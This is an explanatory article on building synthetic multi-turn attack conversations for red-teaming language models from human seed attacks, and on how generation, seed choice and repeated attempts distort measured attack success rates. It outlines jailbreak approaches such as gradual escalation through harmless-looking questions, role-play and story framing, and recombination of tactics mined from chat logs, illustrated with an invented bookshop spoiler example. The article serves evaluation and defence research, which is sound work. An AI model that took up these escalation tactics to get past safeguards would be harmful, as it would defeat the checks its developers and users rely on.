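# Synthetic attack conversations for red-teaming datasets: generating them from human seeds, checking them, and what they do to measured attack success

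## What synthetic attack conversations are and what they are meant to measure

A synthetic attack conversation is an exchange with an AI system in which a language model, rather than a person, wrote some or all of the messages meant to make the system misbehave. Such conversations are used in red teaming, the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. Developers usually give a language model a small collection of attacks written by people as examples and have it write many more. They then run the enlarged collection against a system and report the share of attacks that worked. This share is easy to compute, but it is much harder to establish what it shows about the attacks that people would mount.

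In a harmless, invented example, a bookshop runs a chat assistant that recommends detective novels and must never reveal the murderer. A customer asks who the murderer is in one of the novels, and the assistant declines. She says she has read the book and wants to settle an argument with her brother, and the assistant declines again. Then she asks which characters return in the sequel, and the assistant lists everyone in the household except the doctor, which implies that the doctor is the murderer.

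The assistant is the tested model, and the attack is multi-turn because it runs over several messages. The judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether leaving out the doctor amounts to giving away the ending. If customers try to get the endings of fifty novels and the judge finds that the assistant gave away ten of them, the attack success rate (ASR) over goals is 20%. Suppose the shop shows the customer's conversation to a language model, which writes two hundred similar ones. Her conversation is a seed, the model that writes the new ones is the generator, and the procedure is called augmentation.

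### From human attacks to generated ones

People wrote the early collections. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to beat a classifier, a program that flags offensive messages, by writing messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points a round, with two tries at each point. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through and had workers attack the new version, over three rounds of 1,000 messages each. The workers' average scores fell from round to round as the task grew harder.

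Ganguli and colleagues had people attack conversational language models in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Perez and colleagues instead used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022).

Human attack conversations are still scarce because a person has to read each reply and think of the next move. Dinan's rounds suggest that this work gets slower as models improve. The public set from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) holds 537 conversations, which is plenty to show that a defence fails. Split evenly over twenty kinds of attack, though, it would leave about 27 conversations for each, and a 20% success rate measured on 27 conversations has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Transcripts also become outdated. The customer's third message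 made sense after two refusals of a certain kind, but if a newer assistant replies differently, the recorded message no longer fits the conversation.

Generated attacks cost less than human ones, and developers can make fresh ones for every model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a tool called Petri that needs no human conversations. A researcher describes in a few sentences what to investigate, the tool holds the conversations, and model judges score them. A pilot ran 111 such descriptions against 14 models. The company has also tried to replace a good part of its human attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set out a February 2026 goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) that would match everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds, could do together.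 In October the company declared the goal met, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September on its safeguards against biological weapons. The company judged this itself, by how substantial the two bodies of findings were in aggregate. An automated system could pass that test even if its results were a poor guide to how often a human attacker would succeed.

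### Why a single message is a poor test

A test that sent one message and scored one reply would have passed the bookshop's assistant. Anthropic criticizes such tests, among others, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations published on 13 November. The company notes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it did better on tests somebody built, so the claim can be no sounder than the tests. It objects to single-message tests because people escalate gradually, and a model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard recounts the company's example, in which a user passes off a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner, through a series of questions that each look harmless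 alone. According to the same account, Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model has just said, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

The security company Cisco measured how much single-message tests miss by trying both single-message and conversational attacks on 15 commercial models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% with conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but it also reported that conversations succeeded less often than single messages against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 8% compared with 34%.

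It is odd that the conversations had a lower success rate than the single messages. If each conversation had opened with the corresponding single message, and any bad reply had counted as a success, the conversations could have scored lower only by chance. A drop of 26 points is too large for chance on any plausible number of conversations. The two tests must therefore also differ in their prompts, goals or rule for success, and the gap between their results mixes that difference with the effect of conversation. Separating the two requires defining what each rate measures.

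### A success rate is an estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by starting with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug live three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors want to know what that implies for the people they will treat next. The trial is worth running only because the two percentages estimate survival in that wider population.

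An ASR, they argue, stands in the same relation to a quantity that nobody observes directly, the attack success probability. This quantity has a definite value only after someone has fixed a threat model, which has three components. The success criterion *s* lays down exactly which responses count as undesirable; in the bookshop it would settle the matter of the missing doctor. The goal distribution *D* describes what attackers are after and how often, so that a famous novel may carry more weight than an obscure one. The conditions *C* cover what attackers know and may do, such as how many messages they can send. For a single attempt at each goal, the quantity and its estimate are

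α = Pr[ *s*(response, goal) = 1 ], with goals drawn from *D* and attacks run under *C*

ASR = (number of goals on which the judge finds success) / (number of goals tried)

The developer never has access to the criterion *s* or the distribution *D*, and uses a judge in place of the first and a finite list of goals in place of the second. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends much the same discipline, drawn from laboratory biology, where a reader first asks what an experiment measured and only then which claims the measurement supports.

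Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a worthwhile comparison of two rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. For example, a drug isn't shown to be better if its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year survival rate. Cisco's two rates may not meet this requirement. One could still use each rate to compare models, but the difference between the rates doesn't cleanly measure what conversation adds.

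The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must measure the quantity it stands for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test eight models. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded with no attack applied. Some were ordinary questions, for instance about the subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten requests on political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Some of the apparently unsafe behaviour was therefore models answering questions they were free to answer. A generator that uses such a list as seeds will produce more conversations with the same defect. Mistakes by the judge also harm validity, and the harm is harder to notice when error rates differ between models.

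Precise measurement is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that one could define an undesirable response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but learn nothing about safety.

### How repeated attempts change the quantity

Most of the incoherent comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss come from counting attempts differently. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. If an attacker makes *K* independent attempts and one success is enough, the chance of success is

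1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, the probability of at least one bad response is about 10% for ten attempts, 39% for fifty and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who drew eight responses from a model under each of 49 settings and compared their method with an older one that drew a single response per goal. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the older one. The first rate is the probability that at least one of 392 responses is bad, and the second is the probability that a single response is bad, so the difference between them cannot show that the newer method is the better attack.

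Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition alone works by sending each of the 160 plain requests fifty times to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu's comparison. They used no attack beyond a setting that made the responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in Chu's comparison reached 88% on that model, only five percentage points more than repeating plain requests, although the judges were not identical.

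There is a further wrinkle, and it bears directly on synthetic data. The rate over *K* attempts depends on how *p* varies from goal to goal, and the average of *p* does not settle it. Take one set in which a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, and another in which every goal succeeds a fifth of the time. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. Over ten attempts the first set stays at 20% and the second climbs to 89%. A synthetic set could therefore reproduce the human success rate for one attempt exactly and be wildly wrong for ten. (Human attackers also learn from their failures, so that their attempts are not independent, and the formula is then only a rough guide.)

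Under the rule that one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation, every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with five replies would fail about 10% of the time and one with ten replies about 18%. A generator that writes longer conversations than people do can therefore raise the measured attack success rate even if its attacks are no better.

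The number of attempts behind a published success rate is not always easy to interpret. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the safety company Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 17% per attack would produce that figure.

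### Three distributions and two gaps

Augmentation complicates the goal distribution *D*, because three collections of attacks are now in play. There is the target population, the attacks by stated people under stated conditions to which the rate should apply. There are the seeds, which some particular group of people wrote for some particular purpose. And there is the synthetic set. Each has its own success rate against the same tested model, and the error of the synthetic rate splits into two parts:

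synthetic − target = (synthetic − seeds) + (seeds − target)

Human seeds can differ from the target population even before a generator runs. Dinan and colleagues collected messages from crowdworkers who were trying to beat a classifier, and another 3,000 from crowdworkers who were only asked to write something offensive. Annotators who did not know the origin of the messages compared 100 of these ordinary messages with 100 from the first adversarial round. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and in none of the adversarial ones. Negation was more common in the adversarial messages (23% against 12%), as was figurative language (19% against 11%). The definition of "offensive" was the same for both groups, so one change in the instructions was enough to produce a different population of attacks. Professional testers, bounty hunters and bored customers will presumably differ by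 more than that. One reason Anthropic gave for automating its red teaming was that it may come to face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods can simulate.

The generator introduces distribution drift, which is the gap between the seeds and the synthetic set. Developers can study this drift directly because they have both collections. They seldom have a sample of the target population, so they tend not to examine the gap between that population and their data.

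The two errors can also cancel. Suppose that attacks from the target population succeed 10% of the time, that the seeds came from experts and succeed 25% of the time, and that a poor generator turns them into conversations that succeed 12% of the time. The synthetic rate is nearly right, but only by luck. If a developer then improves the generator until its conversations match the seeds, the estimate will rise to 25% and become much less accurate. Matching the seeds is useful only to the extent that the seeds resemble the target population.

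### What the data are for

How much any of this matters depends on whether developers use the augmented conversations to find failures, train defences or estimate the attack success rate.

Synthetic conversations can drift a great deal and still be useful for finding failures. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism, since one real failure is informative however strange the conversation that led to it. But a drifted set can miss failures in areas the generator never explores, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes separate steps for finding failures and comparing models. Auditor agents vary tasks and environments to look for misbehaviour. When they expose a gap in the existing tests, staff validate the finding and build a fixed test from it, which is then used to compare models.

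When training data drifts, a defence learns to stop the wrong attacks. Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary offensive messages and another on adversarial ones. They scored both by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. The classifier trained on ordinary messages scored 88.0 on ordinary messages and 41.8 on adversarial ones, while the classifier trained on adversarial messages scored 83.7 and 67.6 respectively. The result shows that a defence trained on one source of attacks can perform much worse on another, but it doesn't estimate the loss from training on generated data, because people wrote all of these messages. Some drift may be useful in training if it exposes the defence to attacks that the seeds lack.

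Estimating an attack success rate places the strictest requirements on a synthetic set. The set has to contain the right attacks in the right proportions, and if they succeed more or less often than attacks in the target population, the reported rate will be biased. Generating more conversations does not correct this bias. A rate of 20% measured on 100 human conversations has a margin of error of about 8 points, while the same rate measured on 10,000 generated ones would have a margin of 0.8 points if they were independent. If the true rate for the target population were 27%, it would fall inside the interval from the small human sample but outside the interval from the large synthetic one.

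## Choosing and describing the human seed conversations

Part of this bias can come from the seeds. A transcript alone does not show who wrote it, why, which model they were attacking, or what was removed before publication, so the developer has to find and record these details before generating synthetic conversations.

It helps to define the target population first. For example, a company that runs a general assistant in English might want to know how often, over the next six months, members of the public will succeed when they use the ordinary chat window to seek help that its policy forbids. The published collections all differ from that population, in different ways.

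### Where human seeds come from

Seed conversations can come from hired experts, as in Li and colleagues' set of 537, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), or from an exercise organised for students or volunteers. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise at Sapienza University of Rome. Public chat logs are far larger. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) each gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to chatbots. People also post their own chats to forums, and *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turned 609 such posts about a Korean chatbot into a red-teaming dataset.

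| Source | Attackers and incentive | Model attacked | Filtering before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Paid, experienced red teamers with 30 minutes per attempt | Llama 3 8B under four defences, plus a model trained to forget hazardous biology | No failures, no model replies, many sensitive topics removed |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 48 master's students in two-hour course sessions | Minerva 7B, an Italian-English model | Failures kept |
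| Zheng and colleagues | Visitors trying out and comparing models for free | 25 models, with Vicuna 13B in about half of the conversations | Conversations with detected personal data removed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Anonymous visitors who wanted free access | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Detected personal details removed |
| Choi and colleagues | Anonymous fans showing their chats to one another | Luda, a social chatbot | Noisy screenshots and 30 disputed dialogues removed |

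The MHJ attackers were unusually skilled. The vast majority had tested at least three frontier models before release, and all were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. They worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and up to three of them tried each request. Members of the public, by contrast, choose their own goals, probably have less skill and can spend as long as they like.

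The published set also differs from what these experts produced. The experts' success rates imply about 685 successes on the 240 requests across the four defences, but MHJ holds only 537 conversations, so at least a fifth of the successes are missing. Li and colleagues, with the support of legal counsel, removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the missing successes are not a random sample. They also withheld every model reply, so a generator that works from MHJ receives a person's rephrased request without the refusal that prompted it. Access requires an application, and the licence is for non-commercial use, so a company testing its own product may need separate permission.

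At Sapienza, the organisers assigned students nine tasks, from eliciting gender bias to making the model reveal a hidden word. The students wrote mostly in Italian and succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (14%). On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, they succeeded 48% of the time, so a different choice of tasks would have changed the overall rate. In 51 conversations, the students relied mainly on triggers that other researchers had found by automated search, so those conversations are human attacks only in a loose sense.

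Incentives affect who takes part. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public challenge on image generators, offered leaderboard places and a chance to publish at a workshop. Its organisers aimed their publicity at academics because these rewards would appeal to them. The challenge had 214 participants, 88 of whom submitted prompts. Paying people can bring in a broader group. *STAR* (2024) paid participants at least a living wage for 1,614 hours of red teaming and recorded their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and disability status, but all of them lived in the United States.

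Users in public logs chose their own goals, which makes the logs attractive for the company's purpose, but these users are unusual too. Zheng and colleagues describe the users in their log as mostly hobbyists and researchers. In the English part of that log, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found evaluation sessions in which users put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew people with more toxic requests to their chatbot. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as toxic in their log, 89% were sexual. The classifier categories in their analysis do not include fraud, so a company worried about fraud would miss most of its relevant seeds if it searched the log using the classifier's flags.

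Attacks are rare in such logs, so someone has to search for them. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) searched 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including both of these logs. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both sides scored as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. They left out intent because it is hard to measure reliably. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of the total. The jailbreaks hardly differed from normal conversations on nearly all the measures of complexity, such as readability.

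That may well be true of attacks in toxic language, but this method would count the bookshop customer's conversation as normal because she was polite throughout. It would do the same with any other attack that escalates through harmless-looking questions. Seeds chosen by toxicity will therefore tend to be crude. They will also depend on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran two, which flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user messages, with only 3.7% flagged by both.

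Forum threads involve one more selection step because users decide what to post. The chatbot Luda, which had the persona of a female college student, became popular in South Korea in early 2021. Fans posted screenshots, presumably of the exchanges they thought others would enjoy. Annotators found no test of the chatbot in 300 of the 609 dialogues. The rest included 109 technical tests and 59 attempts to "tame" Luda or treat her as a character in a dating game. Choi and colleagues argue that synthetic datasets cannot adequately represent this mixture of affection and manipulation, but did not test this by generating dialogues for comparison. They also had a worker correct typos after converting the screenshots to text, so the seeds are tidier than what people typed.

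The logs are the best of these starting points for the company's question, and the company's own logs would be better still. MHJ is suited instead to testing how well the assistant withstands skilled attackers who have half an hour for each attempt. A developer who pools the two without labeling the source of each conversation gets a mix that matches neither population.

### Removing duplicates and labelling what remains

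Public red-teaming data contain many copies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that, in a search for datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, many lower-ranked results duplicated higher-ranked originals. Copying is also common within a single conversation log. Zhao and colleagues identified seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online and found that users had pasted them in 9,845 times in total. For one of these prompts, 211 users accounted for 3,903 uses.

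Zheng and colleagues deliberately left duplicates in their log to reflect the real distribution. Their reason is sound, but one copy of each attack is enough for a generator. The developer can keep that copy and record how many times the attack occurred and how many people used it, so the data can be reweighted later.

Near-copies are harder to spot. The 1,364 conversations from Sapienza are "unique branches", which suggests that some share an opening and then diverge. If so, the ones that share an opening are not independent, and the developer should mark them as a group.

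Each remaining seed needs labels for attack type, length, language and outcome. Labelling schemes for attack type are often incompatible. Li and colleagues had their red teamers choose one dominant tactic per conversation, whereas Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several labels, so their shares add up to 180%. Under their scheme, 51% of conversations involved impersonation or a fictional scenario. That figure can't be compared with a share from MHJ until someone relabels one of the sets.

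The developer may not be able to rely on automatic labelling. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the purpose of each Luda conversation, and its overall accuracy was 38%. It tended to label conversations as tests when the human annotators had labelled them as chat. Newer models probably do better, but part of the difficulty is the task itself, since agreement between the human annotators had a kappa of only 0.60 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

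Length should mean the number of attacker messages, recorded separately from the message at which the attack succeeded. Some people continue after a success, so a generator that copies only the total length will learn the wrong pace.

Failed attempts belong in the seed set. A set containing only successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, and it leaves out an ordinary kind of attack, in which someone is refused, tries once more and gives up. The Sapienza data include 1,179 failed attempts, while MHJ includes none.

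Whether a conversation counts as a failed attack depends on what the person was trying to do. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a competition in which attackers tried to extract a secret from a defended model. The fields its data card lists for each chat include the model, the full message history, whether the attacker guessed the secret, and whether the chat took place during the reconnaissance or evaluation phase. Without that last field, practice chats would look like failed attacks. A similar problem arises with two of the collections that Creo and colleagues used, which came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In most of the conversations they sampled from these events and from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, users were asking general questions or trying out the system, not attempting a jailbreak.

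### Splitting by seed and by author

A developer who trains a defence on synthetic conversations, or tunes a generator, needs separate conversations for testing, set aside before generation begins.

Suppose the developer has 100 seeds, generates 20 conversations from each, shuffles all 2,000 and puts a random 20% in the test set. Every test conversation then has 19 siblings from the same seed, of which about 15 on average are in the training set. If the seed was the bookshop conversation, the defence has trained on about 15 versions in which a customer claims to have read the book and then asks about the sequel. It recognises another version in the test set, so its high score is little evidence that it would recognise a customer with a different idea. Removing exact duplicates does not help, because the siblings share a plan but differ in wording.

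Setting aside 20 whole seeds before generation prevents this leak. Because the generator never received these conversations, comparing its output with them is also a fairer test of whether the output resembles human attacks in general or only the examples the generator was given.

Splitting the conversations by author is better still. The Sapienza students wrote an average of about 28 conversations each, and people reuse what works for them. If the developer held out a fifth of these conversations at random, nearly every student would appear on both sides of the split. Holding out all the conversations from ten of the 48 students tests whether a result carries over to new people, which is necessary when the target population is future attackers. The resulting estimate is less precise, because ten people are a small sample however much they write.

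Some collections cannot be split by user. Zheng and colleagues released a conversation identifier, the model, the text, a language tag and moderation results, but no user identifier. Zhao and colleagues released scrambled ("hashed") internet addresses and browser details, which researchers could use to link a user's conversations, although addresses sometimes changed mid-conversation. Splitting by user is also not enough when users copy from one another. Each of the seven pasted prompts had between 45 and 531 users, so the developer would have to keep all conversations built on the same prompt on one side of the split.

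### Ageing

Whether a seed conversation succeeds as an attack depends on both the conversation and the model. Zheng and colleagues ran the same 50 jailbreak conversations against several models, and the success rate was 16% on Llama 2 13B Chat, 34% on GPT-4 and 74% on Alpaca 13B. A developer testing a 2026 model should therefore not assume that an outcome recorded on a 2023 model still applies.

The attacks themselves may change more slowly. In April and May 2023, replies from Zhao and colleagues' chatbot were toxic more often than users' messages. The share of toxic replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. Creo and colleagues analysed the same conversation log over time and found that the toxicity and complexity of user messages stayed roughly constant while the replies became less toxic.

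That finding does not extend to people who adapt to the model in front of them. MHJ's attackers spent up to half an hour finding what worked on a particular defence, so their conversations reflect that defence's weaknesses. Developers who discard attacks that failed on an earlier model may also lose useful ones. At Sapienza, attacks that disguise the wording of a request had the lowest success rate of any attack family, at 9%. A model as small as Minerva 7B may often have been unable to decipher them, and a more capable model might understand the request and comply.

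Groups of attackers also change over time. Creo and colleagues found that conversation length and compressibility differed more between the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON events than between jailbreaking communities and general users. The events presumably used different tasks and models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the participants themselves changed.

The developer should record the date and model for every seed, rerun it on the current model, and keep the original and new outcomes. If a later message in the seed no longer fits the model's new replies, the developer should record where the mismatch begins. Seeds that have stopped working should stay in the set, because dropping them would mean selecting seeds by their success.

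### Consent, personal data and harmful content

The people in these collections agreed to different things. WildChat users accepted a notice about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirmed in a separate window that the researchers could publish it. Users of the LMSYS site accepted its terms of use. Luda's fans posted their screenshots in a forum for one another, which is a weak basis for assuming that they would welcome two hundred variations on an intimate conversation. Nobody asked for consent from the third parties whom users mention.

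Removing personal data can change the mix of attacks. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained personal data. Attempts to extract someone's address or harass a named person are more likely than most to contain such data, so this method probably removes more of them. Zhao and colleagues instead used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in about ten languages, which keeps the conversation but can leave gaps that a generator might reproduce. Replacing each detail with an invented one of the same kind avoids both problems if the developer does it before generation. Otherwise, a real name in one seed can appear in dozens of synthetic conversations.

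Author labels need similar care because they link a person's conversations, which allows a clean split but also makes the person easier to identify. A random code for each author is enough for splitting, and the developer can store the key separately or destroy it.

The licence on a seed dataset may restrict which generator a developer can use. *Value Portrait* (2025) summarises the LMSYS-Chat-1M licence as forbidding attempts to identify individuals and any transfer of the data to third parties. Sending seeds to a generator hosted by another company might count as a transfer. A developer should check whether it does before sending any seeds, or run the generator on its own machines.

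Harmful text can hurt the people who handle it and help attackers hurt others. Choi and colleagues gave the worker who cleaned their dialogues a content warning beforehand and checked on the worker during the job. Zhao and colleagues printed one of the seven copied jailbreak prompts and offer the others only to people who can justify a use in safety research. A developer can likewise restrict access to the seed text while sharing the record that describes it.

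### A record for one seed

The record below describes the bookshop conversation, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seed and author | Seed 17, by customer 09, who wrote three other seeds |
| Target population | Customers who try to learn an ending through the shop's English website chat, November 2026 to April 2027 |
| Source and incentive | The shop's own chat log; unpaid; she wanted to know who the murderer was |
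| Date and tested model | 14 May 2026, assistant version 2 |
| Language and length | English; three customer messages and three replies, all available |
| Attack type | Goal: reveal the murderer. Approach: claim to know the ending, then ask an indirect question |
| Outcome | Two refusals, then success at the third reply |
| Judge | Two staff members, who agreed that leaving out the doctor gave away the ending |
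| Duplicates | One near-copy by the same customer on the next day; merged, with a count of 2 |
| Rerun | 5 October 2026, version 3: two refusals, then failure, because the assistant declined to list the characters in the sequel |
| Consent | Customer agreed to research use and to new conversations based on hers |
| Personal data | Brother's name replaced with an invented one before generation |
| Harmful content | None |
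| Split | Generation set, together with the customer's three other seeds |

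## Generating new conversations from the seeds

After setting aside the test seeds, the developer can give the remaining seeds to a generator. The developer can show it a few conversations and ask for more, or extract the approaches people used and recombine them. The developer can also reduce each conversation to a scenario for a simulated user to play, or train a generator on human conversations. These four designs keep different parts of the seed, and the generator makes up the rest.

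### Showing the generator a few examples

The developer draws a few seeds, say three, and gives them to the generator with a description of the goal and of the system under attack. The generator writes a new conversation, which the developer discards if it is a copy or misses the goal. The developer then draws more seeds and repeats the process.

The generator receives the whole seed, including its wording and pace, but the procedure doesn't determine which features it will imitate. Given the bookshop conversation, it might keep the argument with the brother and change the novel's title, producing barely more than a paraphrase. It might instead drop the brother and keep the idea of asking about a sequel, which could lead to an attack that no customer has tried.

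Each seed is also reused many times. If a developer with 80 seeds generates 2,000 conversations from three examples each, each seed is used 75 times on average, and a vivid detail such as the brother can turn up in dozens of conversations. Generating more conversations doesn't necessarily help. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic conversations and summaries written by one small generator. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of data, after which the results levelled off or got worse. They suspect that further samples from the same generator added less and less new information. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the quality of the trained models and not the variety of attacks.

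A generator that writes a whole conversation at once also writes the assistant's replies, so the attacker's later messages respond to text the target model didn't write.

### Recombining approaches from real logs

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) identified the approaches people used in attacks before writing new ones. They collected single-message conversations from the LMSYS and WildChat logs that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. They ran these prompts on a model with only light safety training and kept the 16,850 that drew a harmful response. They then read about 200 of these and found 35 approaches, such as giving the model a role to play or placing the request inside a story.

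GPT-4 then wrote out the plain request underlying every prompt in the collection and listed the approaches each prompt used, adding new ones where the 35 did not fit. This produced about 105,000 entries, which the researchers grouped into roughly 5,700 distinct approaches based on how similar their definitions were.

To create an attack, WildTeaming drew several approaches at random and had a generator rewrite a plain request using them. One filter removed rewrites that had strayed from the topic, another removed those that were no longer harmful, and the generator wrote replacements. In the released dataset, WildJailbreak, GPT-4 also wrote the plain requests, and each attack combined two to seven approaches. People therefore supplied only the approaches in that dataset, not the goals or the wording.

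WildTeaming is better than PAIR at finding several different attacks on the same goal. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising an attack after seeing the tested model's response. Jiang and colleagues found that the two methods succeeded on nearly the same share of goals against GPT-4, 80% for WildTeaming and 79% for PAIR. But when they averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks on a goal within 30 tries, WildTeaming scored 60% and PAIR 45%.

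*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that attacks on the model Vicuna 7B eventually succeeded on 95% of goals with or without filtering, but filtering cut the average number of tries before a success from 3.6 to 2.5. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the success rate per try would have risen from about 27% to 41%. A developer who reports success per try therefore has to say what the filters removed.

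Jiang and colleagues observed that people in the logs often combined rarer approaches with common ones, but drawing approaches independently at random does not preserve that pattern. The approaches also come only from successful attacks, since all 16,850 prompts had worked against a weakly defended model. Every source conversation had a single message, so the logs contain no examples of how people react to a refusal.

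### Turning a thread into a scenario

In this method, a language model reads the seed thread and writes a short description of what the person wanted, to which it may add a persona. A user simulator uses the description to start a conversation with the tested model. It reads each reply before writing its next message, and it stops when it reaches the goal or a message limit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses this method on WildChat conversations. The simulator receives a summary of the user's intent and a description of the user's style, for example that of a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and puts in little effort.

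The result depends heavily on how much detail the description keeps. "A customer wants to know who the murderer is" preserves the goal of the bookshop seed but loses the claim to have read the book and the question about the sequel. If the description includes the full plan, the simulator may reveal all of it in its first message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two versions of the description. During training, the simulator received a general description, while a judge checked its messages against a more detailed list of sub-goals, so a simulator that merely paraphrased its instructions scored poorly.

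Most developers instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as the user. These models tend to stay on task but write polished, exhaustive messages. Gul and colleagues checked each conversation with three programs that try to distinguish human from generated text. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the assistants they tested, but at least one program classified its text as human only 10.2% of the time.

Some developers start from single requests and have a model invent everything after the opening. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded single requests about images into conversations averaging more than six user messages. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) did something similar with text in *Robust Critics*. They argue that multi-turn attack methods come without datasets because the attacks are specific to one model and one conversation. Li and colleagues' MHJ, a dataset of multi-turn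 attacks, is an exception, but the reason is sound.

### What personas add

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, tested how much a persona changes what a generator writes. They generated harmful comments for Reddit threads to test programs that detect such comments. Each persona combined a user profile with a harmful strategy. GPT-4o wrote the profile from a seed thread, a type of user (newcomer, regular or longtime) and randomly chosen forums. The researchers then paired it at random with a strategy from a fixed list, such as provoking people by raising a sensitive topic. Given the persona and a real thread, the generator replied to the thread's last comment. For comparison, the researchers also generated comments from the thread alone, the thread and the profile, and the thread and the strategy.

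The table shows the main results for the trolling strategies, with 3,000 comments per generator. Self-BLEU measures how much the comments repeat one another's phrases, so lower is better. Entropy measures how evenly the comments spread over ten types of trolling.

| Generator | Persona | Self-BLEU | Vocabulary | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 3.88 | 4,044 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 1.70 | 6,776 | 2.70 |
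| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | No | 1.75 | 4,394 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | Yes | 1.21 | 6,890 | 2.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.26 | 4,707 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.52 | 6,902 | 2.77 |

A set with 2^*H* equally common types has an entropy of *H* bits, so for Llama, personas raised the effective number of types from about 4.8 to 6.5. Part of this increase came directly from the researchers telling the generator to use six different strategies. A plot of GPT-4o's comments shows that the profile and the strategy each widened the range of content on their own, but the table only compares using both with using neither.

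Unrealistic profiles can also raise these measures of variety, because they differ from the others. One published profile describes a yacht captain from San Diego who is most active in forums about a combat flight game, a cryptocurrency and anorexia. Such a person may exist, but drawing forums at random from a list of about 30,000 will produce many profiles like this one and few that resemble the people who actually troll.

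Type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, can also be misleading because it tends to be higher for a small amount of text. When Lee and colleagues switched from trolling to openly abusive content, GPT-4o without personas refused so often that its output had a vocabulary of only 152 words. It still had by far the best type-token ratio in that comparison, 0.367 against 0.056 with personas.

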